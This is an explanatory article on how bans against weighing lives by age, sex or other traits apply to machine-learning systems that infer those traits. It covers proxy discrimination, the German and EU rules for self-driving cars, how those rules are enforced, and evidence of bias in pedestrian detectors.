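# Enforcing bans on weighing lives by age, sex and other traits when AI models infer those traits

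## What the bans say and why deleting a trait does not remove it

Many rules forbid deciding who bears a harm based on age, sex, race or disability. Ethics codes and anti-discrimination statutes contain such bans, and German law and an EU regulation contain one for self-driving cars. Machine-learning models now make or help make many of the decisions these rules govern, and a model can often infer a trait that its developers withheld. A ban that covers only the input data therefore does not stop a model from using a trait it has inferred.

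Suppose a self-driving car rounds a bend and meets two people on the road, one about eighty years old and the other about twenty. It cannot stop in time and will hit one of them whichever path it takes. The rule forbids choosing between them by age. The developers followed the rule as they understood it. The software has no field for age, and no engineer wrote an instruction about old or young people. But the cameras record how tall the two people are, how fast they walk and whether one of them leans on a stick, and the steering model learned from many driving scenes which paths earn a good score. The car swerves towards the younger person. Whether it has broken the rule depends on what "choosing by age" means, and on facts about the model that nobody can learn from its list of inputs.

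Age here is a *protected trait*, a personal characteristic that, under some rule, must not decide how people fare. The swerve is a *harm allocation*, a decision about who bears a risk, an injury or a denial of care when not everyone can be spared. The car follows a *learned policy*, a rule for acting that a model has acquired from data or reward and that is not written in its code. Such policies can pick up patterns that no one intended to teach. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes an employer who consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges. A computer that learns from those decisions may go on to reject women.

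The college degree in that example is a *proxy*, a feature or combination of features that carries information about a protected trait and can stand in for it. A *blind model* is one that does not receive the trait as an input. Researchers call relying on blind models "fairness through unawareness". *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) summarizes the prevailing view that leaving the trait out is generally not enough to prevent discrimination and may also make predictions worse for everyone.

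### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The nearest US term is disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids adverse decisions taken "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (quoted in Swisher 2026, *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*). The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that the law restricts the use of race or sex even when that use is rational, so it is no defence that the trait predicts something useful. This causes much of the trouble with proxies, because when a trait helps to predict loan defaults or job performance, a model can predict them better by inferring the trait from other data.

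Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The nearest US term is disparate impact. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst describe the three steps of a disparate impact case under Title VII. The plaintiff first shows that a practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff may reply that a less discriminatory alternative was available. The US and foreign terms match only roughly because, according to Hellman, US law draws a sharper line between direct and indirect discrimination than other legal systems do.

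A blind model that reconstructs a trait does not fit neatly into either direct or indirect discrimination. The case looks indirect because the developers adopted no rule about the trait, but the model's decisions may still depend on the trait.

### Redundant encoding

Deleting a trait from a person's record does not remove it if the rest of the record also contains it, a problem called redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination through redundant encoding among the unfair practices that its definition of fairness is meant to rule out. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gives redundant encodings as the reason why "unawareness", or ignoring the trait, is ineffective. Barocas and Selbst (2016) described the wider problem to lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, writing that some of the useful regularities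 that data mining finds are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

Their testimony describes Evolv, a company that built software to predict which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that one of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American cities are segregated, that distance can correlate strongly with race, and Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious way to say how strong such a correlation must be to be a concern.

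Dropping one feature may not help much anyway. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. If age helps to predict those outcomes and the developer deletes the age column, every feature that correlates with age becomes more useful than before, because it supplies some of the missing information. Hellman argues that if developers cannot use postcodes, training will pick out other features that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well, and that if those are forbidden too, it will pick out more. This substitution requires no motive. The chapter *Classification*, from a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, goes further, saying that with enough features the model after the deletion is essentially the same function as the model before it. Its example is an invented start-up that predicts income from DNA. The start-up's model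 would beat random guessing in the United States because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry correlates with income, and removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this.

Combinations of features matter more here than single ones. When the textbook was written, visiting the website Pinterest correlated slightly with being female, but the correlation was far too weak to classify anyone. A whole browsing history contains many such correlations, and a classifier that combines them is fairly accurate.

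Bayes' rule shows how fast weak clues add up. In the form that Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, applies to proxies, the odds that a person belongs to a group after one sees a clue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the clue, that is, by how many times likelier the clue is inside the group than outside it. Suppose that half the pedestrians in a town are old and half are young, so that the odds start at 1 to 1, and that three clues (a slow walk, a stick, a hat, say) are each three times likelier among the old. If the clues are independent within each age group, their strengths multiply:

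- one clue gives odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%;
- two clues give 9 to 1, or 90%;
- three clues give 27 to 1, or 96%.

A reviewer who checks features one at a time and flags any that identifies old people with 80% certainty would pass all three, yet the model could still infer age almost exactly from them together. Such a review measures each feature's *proxy capacity*, or how well a protected trait can be reconstructed from that feature alone. Every feature can have a low proxy capacity even when the trait can be inferred from the full list with near-certainty. The combined certainty also depends on how common the group is. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the same three features raise the probability to only about 46%, and it takes six such features to reach 96%.

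The arithmetic assumes that the clues are independent. If the people who carry sticks are mostly the people who walk slowly, the stick adds little once the pace is known, and three perfect copies of one clue leave the odds at 3 to 1. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters in real data. The researchers used the health records of about 5.2 million US patients to train models to predict self-reported race, first from names and addresses alone and then with over a thousand further features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures. On a measure whose maximum is 1, the score rose from 0.933 to 0.944 when every patient counted equally, and from 0.585 to 0.621 when every racial group counted equally. These gains were far smaller than a thousand independent clues would have given. Models without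 names and addresses never did as well as models that had them.

This finding qualifies the textbook claim but doesn't refute it. Names and addresses did reveal a good deal about race, and the finding concerns one trait in one kind of record. But it does mean that nobody can assume a large dataset reveals a trait. Someone has to measure how well the features together predict it. Cheng and colleagues mention a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes, the proxy people usually suspect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures proxies jointly by training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the other features and recording how well it does. In its experiments on seven datasets, proxies combined with biased labels could produce far more discrimination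 than a shortage of training examples from the disadvantaged group.

### Three readings of "does not use the trait"

A developer who says that a model does not use age may mean one of three things. On the *input reading*, age is not among the model's inputs. On the *influence reading*, age does not change the decision, however the model infers it. On the *outcome reading*, results do not differ between age groups. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) draws similar distinctions while surveying rival definitions and concludes that no single definition is clearly the correct one.

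The readings can easily give different results. Suppose that 80% of young pedestrians walk fast and 80% of old ones walk slowly. A car repeatedly encounters random pairs of one old and one young person, and can spare only one person in each pair. Here are three policies it could follow.

One policy steers towards the faster walker, who has the better chance of jumping clear, and picks at random when both walk at the same pace. The young person is faster in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8). The two match in another 32%, and the random pick goes against the young person in half of those, or 16% of all pairs. The young therefore bear the risk in 80% of cases. Another policy estimates age from height, posture and gait and steers towards the person it estimates to be younger. If it ranks 80% of pairs correctly, the young again bear the risk in 80% of cases. A third policy is given each person's age, compares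 their pace with what is usual at that age, and steers towards whoever is faster for their age, which splits the risk evenly.

| Policy: steer towards | Input reading | Influence reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| the faster walker | satisfied | satisfied | failed (80 to 20) |
| the person with the lower estimated age | satisfied | failed | failed (80 to 20) |
| the person who is quicker for their age | failed | failed | satisfied (50 to 50) |

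The faster-walker policy and the estimated-age policy can run on the same camera images and produce the same casualty figures. An inspector who checks inputs and outcomes, and nothing else, cannot tell them apart. (A coin toss would satisfy all three readings, at the price of ignoring who could get out of the way.)

The input reading is the easiest of the three to check. According to *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), an examiner can establish whether a system uses a protected feature by inspecting the code or running experiments. The paper notes that experiments can also measure a gap in outcomes, but that measuring the gap does not establish its cause, which matters to both the legal argument and the choice of remedy. The outcome reading is also stricter than the law of indirect discrimination, which lets the decision-maker justify a gap. Under that law, a manufacturer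 could try to defend the faster-walker policy by arguing that it saves lives.

The influence reading seems closest to the aim of a ban on choosing by age, but it is the hardest to test. A trait is *encoded* in a model if an observer can read it from the model's internal state, and *used* if changing that information changes the decision. Evidence that a trait is encoded does not show that it is used. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) argues that an insurer who builds on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a large general-purpose model converts its raw data, has to assess which attributes they reveal and, separately, how those attributes affect the price.

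Scholars also disagree about when a proxy's influence counts as the influence of the trait. Under the test in Prince and Schwarcz's *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), a neutral practice is proxy discrimination if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because of its unequal effect on the protected group. Intent is not required. Hellman discusses their example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but whose model uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only through its correlation with the genes. Hellman reads the test as requiring all of a feature's predictive power to come from the trait, and objects that it would then not cover postcodes in lending, since they also track income and wealth. However, Prince and Schwarcz's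 wording, "at least in part", could cover postcodes. The faster-walker policy does not appear to be proxy discrimination under either version of the test, provided that pace predicts who gets clear equally well among people of the same age.

One test for discrimination is to switch the trait, hold everything else fixed and see whether the decision changes. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) shows when this test is unreliable. In its example, drawn from a German credit dataset, a system rates a male applicant a good risk, and his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status are enough to explain the rating. Switching his gender would not change it. But the dataset contains no single women who want a car loan, so the explanation fits only men. The paper also proves that wherever such a proxy exists, one can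 build two systems that make the same decisions for every real person, yet one passes the switching test and the other fails because they treat people who do not exist differently. A road test using an eighty-year-old who looks and moves exactly like a twenty-year-old could mislead in the same way.

Because of difficulties like these, Swisher argues that the law should test how much a person's classification reveals about a trait, rather than whether a decision-maker "used" the trait. He would presume discrimination once that amount passes a fixed threshold. Plaintiffs would no longer have to find the feature responsible among hundreds, which is a real gain, but the proposal moves the ban towards the outcome reading. Dwork and colleagues gave examples in which groups fare equally while individuals are treated in blatantly unfair ways. The age-adjusted car is another example, because it reaches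 its even split by sometimes steering towards a woman who is quick for eighty but still slower than the twenty-year-old beside her.

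## The German and European rule for self-driving cars

Since 2021, Germany has had a ban of the kind that the swerving car may have broken, and the European Union has had one since 2022. The German text is based on a guideline in an ethics report, and the EU text closely resembles the German one. The guideline's wording changed when it was made law, and the changes bear on whether the ban covers everything that a car with a learned policy does or only what its makers wrote into it.

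### From guideline 9 to the statute

In 2016 the German transport minister set up an Ethics Commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 2017 report contains twenty guidelines. Guideline 7 puts human life above animals and property. Guideline 8 states that a choice between one life and another depends on the situation, and that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer in advance. For unavoidable accidents, guideline 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same guideline, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

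The commission could not agree on how the number of people harmed should count. One argument was based on a Constitutional Court ruling about hijacked aircraft, under which the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that treats them as mere instruments. The opposing argument was that nobody knows who a car's victims will be when engineers program it, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The report rules out offsetting some lives against others but leaves some room for minimising harm when several people are already in immediate danger.

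The second argument also explains why choosing by age differs from choosing by the number of people. The argument holds only if the program lowers the risk equally for everyone. People do not know in advance whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group, but an eighty-year-old knows that a car programmed to favour the young will put her at a disadvantage.

The federal government turned part of this into law. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) is the bill, with an explanatory memorandum, and parliament passed it almost unchanged in the same year. Section 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act now requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that

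- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) takes account of the importance of different legal interests when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life first;
- (c) provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

Clause (c) is narrower than guideline 9 because it applies only to danger to life, while the guideline covers unavoidable accidents in general. The difference may be small in practice, since most collisions at speed endanger life. The clause is wider in the traits it covers. The named traits moved from the rule into the memorandum, where they follow the word *etwa* ("such as"), so the list is now open. The ban on offsetting victims and the sentence about reducing the number of injuries both disappeared.

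The EU's ban is in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Point 2.1.1.1 of Annex II says that when an automated driving system cannot avoid risking one life or another, it may not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Point 2.1.1.2 adds that the system must not rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside. A German ordinance of 2022 contains the same rule about occupants. This rule is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

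| | Guideline 9 (2017) | Road Traffic Act (2021) | German ordinance (2022) | EU Annex II (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | no distinction | no further weighting | refers to the Act | no weighting |
| Traits named | age, gender, physical or mental constitution | none; examples in the memorandum | none | none |
| Number of people | no offsetting, but reducing injuries may be justifiable | silent | silent | silent |
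| Occupants and others | risk-creators may not sacrifice the uninvolved | silent | occupants may not come first | occupants may not come first |

The rule about occupants forbids manufacturers from ranking a pedestrian below a passenger, but not the reverse. It is much easier to apply than the ban on personal weighting, because a car can detect who is inside it.

A manufacturer has to guess whether a car should steer towards the smaller group. Point 2.1.1 of the EU annex requires the system to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, which could be read either way. The answer also matters for protected traits such as age. If children mostly cross the road in groups and old people mostly cross alone, a car that always spares the larger group will spare children more often, even though it gives age no weight. Counting heads is a neutral rule with an unequal result, like the faster-walker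 policy, and clause (c) does not forbid it.

### Whether "provide for" covers a learned preference

Both legal texts prohibit a system from *providing for* a weighting (in German, *vorsehen*). A system clearly does this if an engineer writes an age multiplier into its software. It is less clear whether it does so if the preference came from training and nobody asked for it.

The memorandum supports a narrow reading of the rule, because the German federal government refers there to driving processes that engineers program in advance and to a framework for programming parameters. The drafters seem to have pictured a table of values in which the manufacturer leaves the row for age empty. A model that doesn't receive age as an input would then comply automatically, as it does on the input reading.

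The ordinance that implements the Act supports the influence reading instead. Section 3(8) of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) requires the car to detect road users, bystanders, animals and objects, then to weigh the risks on the basis of section 1e(2) no. 2 and predict how everyone will move. The car must then carry out a manoeuvre that conforms to the outcome of that weighing and to section 1e(2) no. 2. Because the manoeuvre itself must conform, a swerve that depends on an inferred age breaks the rule, however the dependence arose.

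The wider reading seems better, because otherwise a manufacturer could escape the ban by training a preference instead of programming it, and pedestrians would be no safer. But even the wider reading doesn't go as far as the outcome reading, which would also ban a gap in casualty rates. The texts forbid only weighting *on the basis of* a characteristic.

### The clause on vulnerability

Point 2.1.2 of the EU annex may conflict with the ban. Under it, "the vulnerability of road users involved should be taken into account" when the system avoids or mitigates a collision. In traffic policy, vulnerable road users are usually people not protected by a vehicle's shell, such as pedestrians and cyclists. If the word means only this, the car may give a cyclist more room than a van without considering anyone's age. But old people can die from impacts that young people would survive, and a person on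 crutches may be unable to jump aside. If vulnerability includes frailty, the car has to estimate traits, such as age, that it may not use to weigh lives.

The manufacturer of the car in the opening example could use this to argue that the car spared the eighty-year-old because the twenty-year-old was more likely to get out of the way or to survive.

One answer is to apply the two points at different times. Vulnerability would govern ordinary caution, such as slowing down near a care home, and the ban would apply once danger to one life or another had become unavoidable. But a car works with probabilities. It may calculate a 30% chance of hitting someone on one path and a 20% chance on the other, and the regulation does not set the probability at which a collision counts as unavoidable. A firmer answer is that the ban ought to prevail where both apply, because it uses "shall not" while the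 vulnerability point uses "should". It is still unclear whether an estimate of injury that depends on age is itself a weighting by age.

### Changes up to 2026

The German ban still applies to approvals. An act of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance, but section 3(8) still ties the car's weighing of risks to section 1e(2) no. 2.

The European Commission amended the 2022 EU regulation in the same spring through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dated 3 March. ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 24 March and opened mass-market approval to cars that park themselves. The amendment changes the annexes, which contain the ban, so a manufacturer has to work from the amended text, not the 2022 wording quoted here.

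Until then, driverless vehicles had come onto the EU market for specific uses through a small-series scheme, which restricted how many vehicles of a type could be registered. Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU law, reproduces the Commission's account of that scheme. Small fleets have too few serious accidents for casualty statistics to show whether a driving system treats old and young people differently, so any check has to come from testing.

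In June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted a regulation on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. The proposal covers passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An earlier survey, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), found that the UN and EU rules then in force defined safety in technical terms, as the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard limits how much danger a car creates, but on its own it doesn't settle who may bear the danger. A very safe car could still steer towards the older person in every one of its rare dilemmas, so a ban on weighing people by personal traits needs its own clause, like point 2.1.1.1.

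### How Germany enforces the ban

Enforcement begins with the manufacturer, which must make a binding declaration under section 1f(3) no. 4 of the Act that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e(2), including the ban. The manufacturer must submit the declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt), which approves vehicles, and include it in the operating manual.

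The manufacturer then applies for an operating permit. The application contains a declaration of compliance, the manual, a safety concept, an IT security concept, a functional description and a catalogue of test scenarios. The authority examines the documents, may demand further information, and grants the permit if the vehicle complies with section 3(8) and the technical annex and does not endanger anyone's life or health.

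It was uncertain from the start how far the authority would test each requirement. When the German government drafted the bill, UN standards for self-driving vehicles were still being prepared, and it did not want to slow the technology down. Where the authority could not yet test a requirement, the manufacturer's declaration would be enough for a transitional period.

The ordinance has since added tests. The authority selects scenarios based on the manufacturer's catalogue, and the car must drive in simulations, on a test track and in real traffic. Under the pass criteria of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the car must not touch a pedestrian who crosses at up to 7 km/h or a cyclist who crosses at up to 25 km/h, and when it turns across oncoming traffic it must stay more than three seconds from a collision. Other criteria cover safe distances, lane changes and vehicles that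 cut in. All the criteria measure whether the car hits someone, without comparing who is hit. The testers may use pedestrian dummies, which must resemble real people in the properties that matter to the sensors, but the ordinance does not require pairs of dummies that differ only in apparent age.

The authority could already insist on simulated dilemmas in which only a person's age changes. The annex requires at least a simulation of every requirement in the ordinance that is relevant to the car's operating area, and section 3(8), which incorporates the ban, is such a requirement.

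But the minimum amount of testing would be too small. The annex requires at least three combinations of parameters for each dangerous scenario the manufacturer has identified. Suppose a car steers towards the younger person in 80% of dilemmas, and the three runs are independent. It would steer towards the younger person in all three runs about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). A car that steers towards each person equally often would do the same one time in eight, so three runs cannot reliably distinguish the two cars.

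After approval, the authority has stronger powers. It must consent to changes to an approved vehicle before they are used, a requirement that should cover a retrained driving model. It can also demand access to software and algorithms. It can suspend the permit if it has good reason to suspect a breach, and must revoke it if the manufacturer's declaration was false or the cars no longer meet section 1e(2). These sanctions are serious, but someone first has to discover the breach. The authority could find an explicit age multiplier by reading the software, but it would find a learned preference only by running the model on suitable scenarios.

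Accident records will not reveal it either. The bill lists thirteen kinds of data that the vehicle's keeper must store when there is an accident, a near-accident, an unplanned swerve, a malfunction or an intervention by the human supervisor:

- the vehicle's identification number, position, speed and acceleration;
- the times when the autonomous function and any alternative manoeuvres were in use;
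- system monitoring data with the software version, and the state of the safety systems, lights and power supply;
- weather and surroundings, network quality, and commands received from outside.

The data annex of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr still lists the same thirteen items after the 2026 amendment, and none of them describes the people in danger. The ordinance treats the list as exhaustive. After a fatal swerve, an investigator could therefore use the stored data to establish that the car turned left at 48 km/h in the rain. The police would know who died, but the data would not show who had been standing on the right, how the car had interpreted its sensor readings of either person, or how the software had scored the two paths.

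The German government restricted the recording to certain events for data minimisation, and few pedestrians would want passing cars to keep estimates of their age. But the record omits the comparison that would show a breach of clause (c).

### Legal wording and driving code

Critics of these rules object that they address human readers while the thing they regulate runs on numbers. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a book on moral dilemmas by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who state the demand in one line: "Regulation needs to talk to code". A simple planner shows the difficulty. Suppose that the software gives each possible path a cost by adding up, over everyone nearby,

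weight × probability of hitting the person × expected severity of the injury,

and then takes the cheapest path. Clause (c) clearly requires the weight to be the same for everybody. It does not tell the engineer whether the severity may depend on how frail a person looks, or whether the probability may depend on how fast the person can move. An engineer can enter an identical weight for every pedestrian and still build a car that regularly steers towards the young. And a model that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain no separate quantity for weight, probability or severity, so there is nothing to set equal.

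Somebody has to translate the rule into such quantities before the car can drive. If the legislature does not do it, the manufacturer will, leaving a private company to make the ethical decision that the law was supposed to make. The strongest version of the criticism is that the present rules can be translated in so many ways that they do not meaningfully constrain a car's behaviour. I think that goes too far for an explicit multiplier, which the ban does rule out, but the criticism is largely right for learned policies.

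The German government had already defended abstract rules in its memorandum, arguing that no legislature can regulate every dilemma, that any list of cases would have gaps, and that a general rule would better set a framework for programming. It added that such rules must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and of life and bodily integrity.

This is a good argument against a list of cases, but the critics' complaint is that the German rule has no measure of compliance. Supplying one would not require parliament to resolve a single dilemma, because a rule can be general and still be testable. For example, a rule that the choice of path must not change when two people of different ages swap places would cover any number of situations, and a regulator could check it in simulation after deciding how much deviation to tolerate. The 2025 paper *A Review of Conceptualizations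 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* similarly finds the wording of German law as a whole ambiguous or even contradictory, which leaves developers in significant legal uncertainty.

Hölzer is sceptical about how much a manufacturer can control. Current systems cannot reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. A car with a learned driving policy can still do what the ban forbids, because weak clues such as posture can influence its choices without any reliable estimate of age. Hölzer expects some unequal treatment to persist for technical reasons, and wants policymakers to decide how much is acceptable.

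He also proposes that cars should brake by default in crash situations and not swerve. This would remove much of the problem, since a car that only brakes in its lane does not select a victim by steering. When another vehicle cuts in too close, the ordinance already requires the car to brake to reduce the impact, and gives braking priority over a swerve that can no longer succeed. However, a braking car will sometimes hit a person it could have steered around safely, unless the rule makes an exception for a clear escape path.

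### What the public prefers

Paulo and Kirchmair want public opinion to inform these rules, once it has been checked for bias and combined with moral theory. The largest source of evidence on public opinion is the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose who should die. The characters differed in number and in traits such as age, sex and social status. The site collected 40 million responses in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones. They also tended to spare the young over the old, which the German guideline had forbidden a year earlier.

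The Moral Machine forced participants to choose which side to save. In a 2020 study with fewer than 1,000 participants, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat both sides equally. Hölzer reports that the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% with this option, and that preferences based on other personal traits fell similarly. Much of the apparent support for ranking people by their traits had come from the lack of an equal-treatment option. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, has explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy.

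Whether people also reject counting lives is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair cite the Bigman and Gray study as showing that 81.6% still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9% chose equal treatment. They treat this preference for the larger group as perhaps the most important finding of their book. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and found that the figures appear to be the other way round, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. He says this may be a misreading and needs clarification. If he is right, the study does not support a law that orders cars to spare the larger group, and the lack of a German or EU rule on numbers looks less like a failure to follow public opinion.

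The answers are also less definite than the percentages make them seem. A respondent can answer "treat them equally" without choosing what the car should do, but the car will still stay in its lane, brake or swerve. The result supports the ban on personal weighting, but a manufacturer cannot use it to decide which of these the car should do.

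## How driving software can favour some people without being told to

A trait that no engineer mentioned can affect a self-driving car's choice of path at several points in its software. A detector may miss some people more often than others. A planner may calculate that a collision would hurt some people more than others. A model that learns from human drivers or judges may pick up their preferences about whom to protect.

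### From camera image to steering

Most self-driving systems split driving into steps. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of nearby objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares the paths the car could take and picks one, and a controller follows it by steering, accelerating and braking.

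The planner receives only the list, so its developers can limit the information it receives about people. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, built a driving agent that receives four numbers about each nearby pedestrian or cyclist: the distance ahead, the distance to the side, and the relative speed in each of those directions. The agent cannot react to a stoop or a walking stick, which the numbers don't describe, but it could still react to a slow walk because they include relative speed.

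An end-to-end model has no such list. A single neural network, trained on many hours of driving, converts camera images into a path or a steering command. Its inner layers may do something like perception and prediction, but no engineer specifies what passes between them, so anything the cameras record about a person can affect the final decision. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related research trend towards letting general-purpose language models, or vision-language models that also take images, make driving decisions. These models bring everyday knowledge that nobody has to program, along with any prejudices they learned with it.

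### Pedestrians the detector misses

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. Its miss rate is the share of people for whom it draws no adequate box. A person the detector misses is left off the planner's list and so does not affect the choice of path, even if the developers gave everyone equal weight.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared how well eight ready-made detectors found pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. They used street images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, with the larger pedestrians labelled by skin type. They scored each detector by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. When a box had to overlap the true one by at least 75% to count as correct, the average score was 67.1%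 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but placed the boxes less exactly around people with darker skin. That could matter when a car passes close to someone, though it is far less dangerous than missing the person.

The gap remained when the researchers excluded partly hidden people, and also when they looked only at daytime images. But the test images contained only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, compared with 387 lighter-skinned ones, and by the paper's calculation a score for the smaller group could be wrong by up to 17 percentage points.

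Age makes a much bigger difference. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, then tested eight newer detectors on four datasets, after annotators had marked 20,115 pedestrians as children or adults and 16,070 as male or female. On average the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Children did significantly worse in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The miss rates also rose at night, for everyone:

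| Average miss rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed men and women at similar rates by day, but at night six of the eight missed significantly more women. The overall gap by skin tone was under half a percentage point. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it first appears. Li and colleagues also used BDD100K for skin tone, and they counted a person as found at 50% overlap, the threshold at which Wilson and colleagues had seen almost no difference.

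The relative gap between miss rates for children and adults was no smaller in more accurate detectors. The weakest of the eight missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, 1.4 times the adult rate. One of the best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, about five times the adult rate. A manufacturer that reports only an overall miss rate could halve it while helping children much less than adults.

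Suppose a car must take one of two paths, with a child on one and an adult on the other, and it takes whichever path looks empty. At the average miss rates, and if the detector's errors are independent, the detector finds the adult but misses the child in 33% of cases (0.439 × 0.762), and finds the child but misses the adult in 13%. This kind of error therefore sends the car towards the child two and a half times as often as towards the adult. A real car should do much better, since it processes many images a second and usually has other sensors, but a detector that misses a small figure in one image is likely to miss it in the next one too. A ban on weighting people by personal characteristics, like the German one, fits this case badly because the software didn't detect the child and so gave no weight to the child's age.

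*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of posture on a larger scale, testing eight detectors, including three versions of the recent general-purpose detector YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At a moderate confidence threshold, the average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs straight and together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was 4.9 points higher for straight arms than for bent ones, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. A driver sees people from the side when they are crossing the road. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for a part of the head. The patterns held among pedestrians who appeared large in the image, so size alone does not explain them.

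Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not measure age, but posture could be a proxy for it. People who shuffle keep their legs closer together than people who stride, and a walking frame can hide part of the legs, so detectors could plausibly miss frail old people more often than other adults. The study does not establish this, and the one by Li and colleagues cannot, because it grouped all adults together.

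Hölzer traces unequal treatment of this kind to sensors, data and algorithms. Sensors have physical limits, and small objects are harder to detect. In the images Li and colleagues examined, the boxes marking children were small, as were those marking the pedestrians every detector missed. Better cameras would help, but a child would still fill fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

A model can miss people from groups that are rare in its training images. Children made up less than 3% of the people with age labels in the four test datasets, and training sets collected on similar streets probably contain few children too. According to Hölzer, developers have to label the people in their images by category to correct such a shortage. A company that refuses to record age anywhere, to keep its model from using it, therefore cannot check whether the model misses children.

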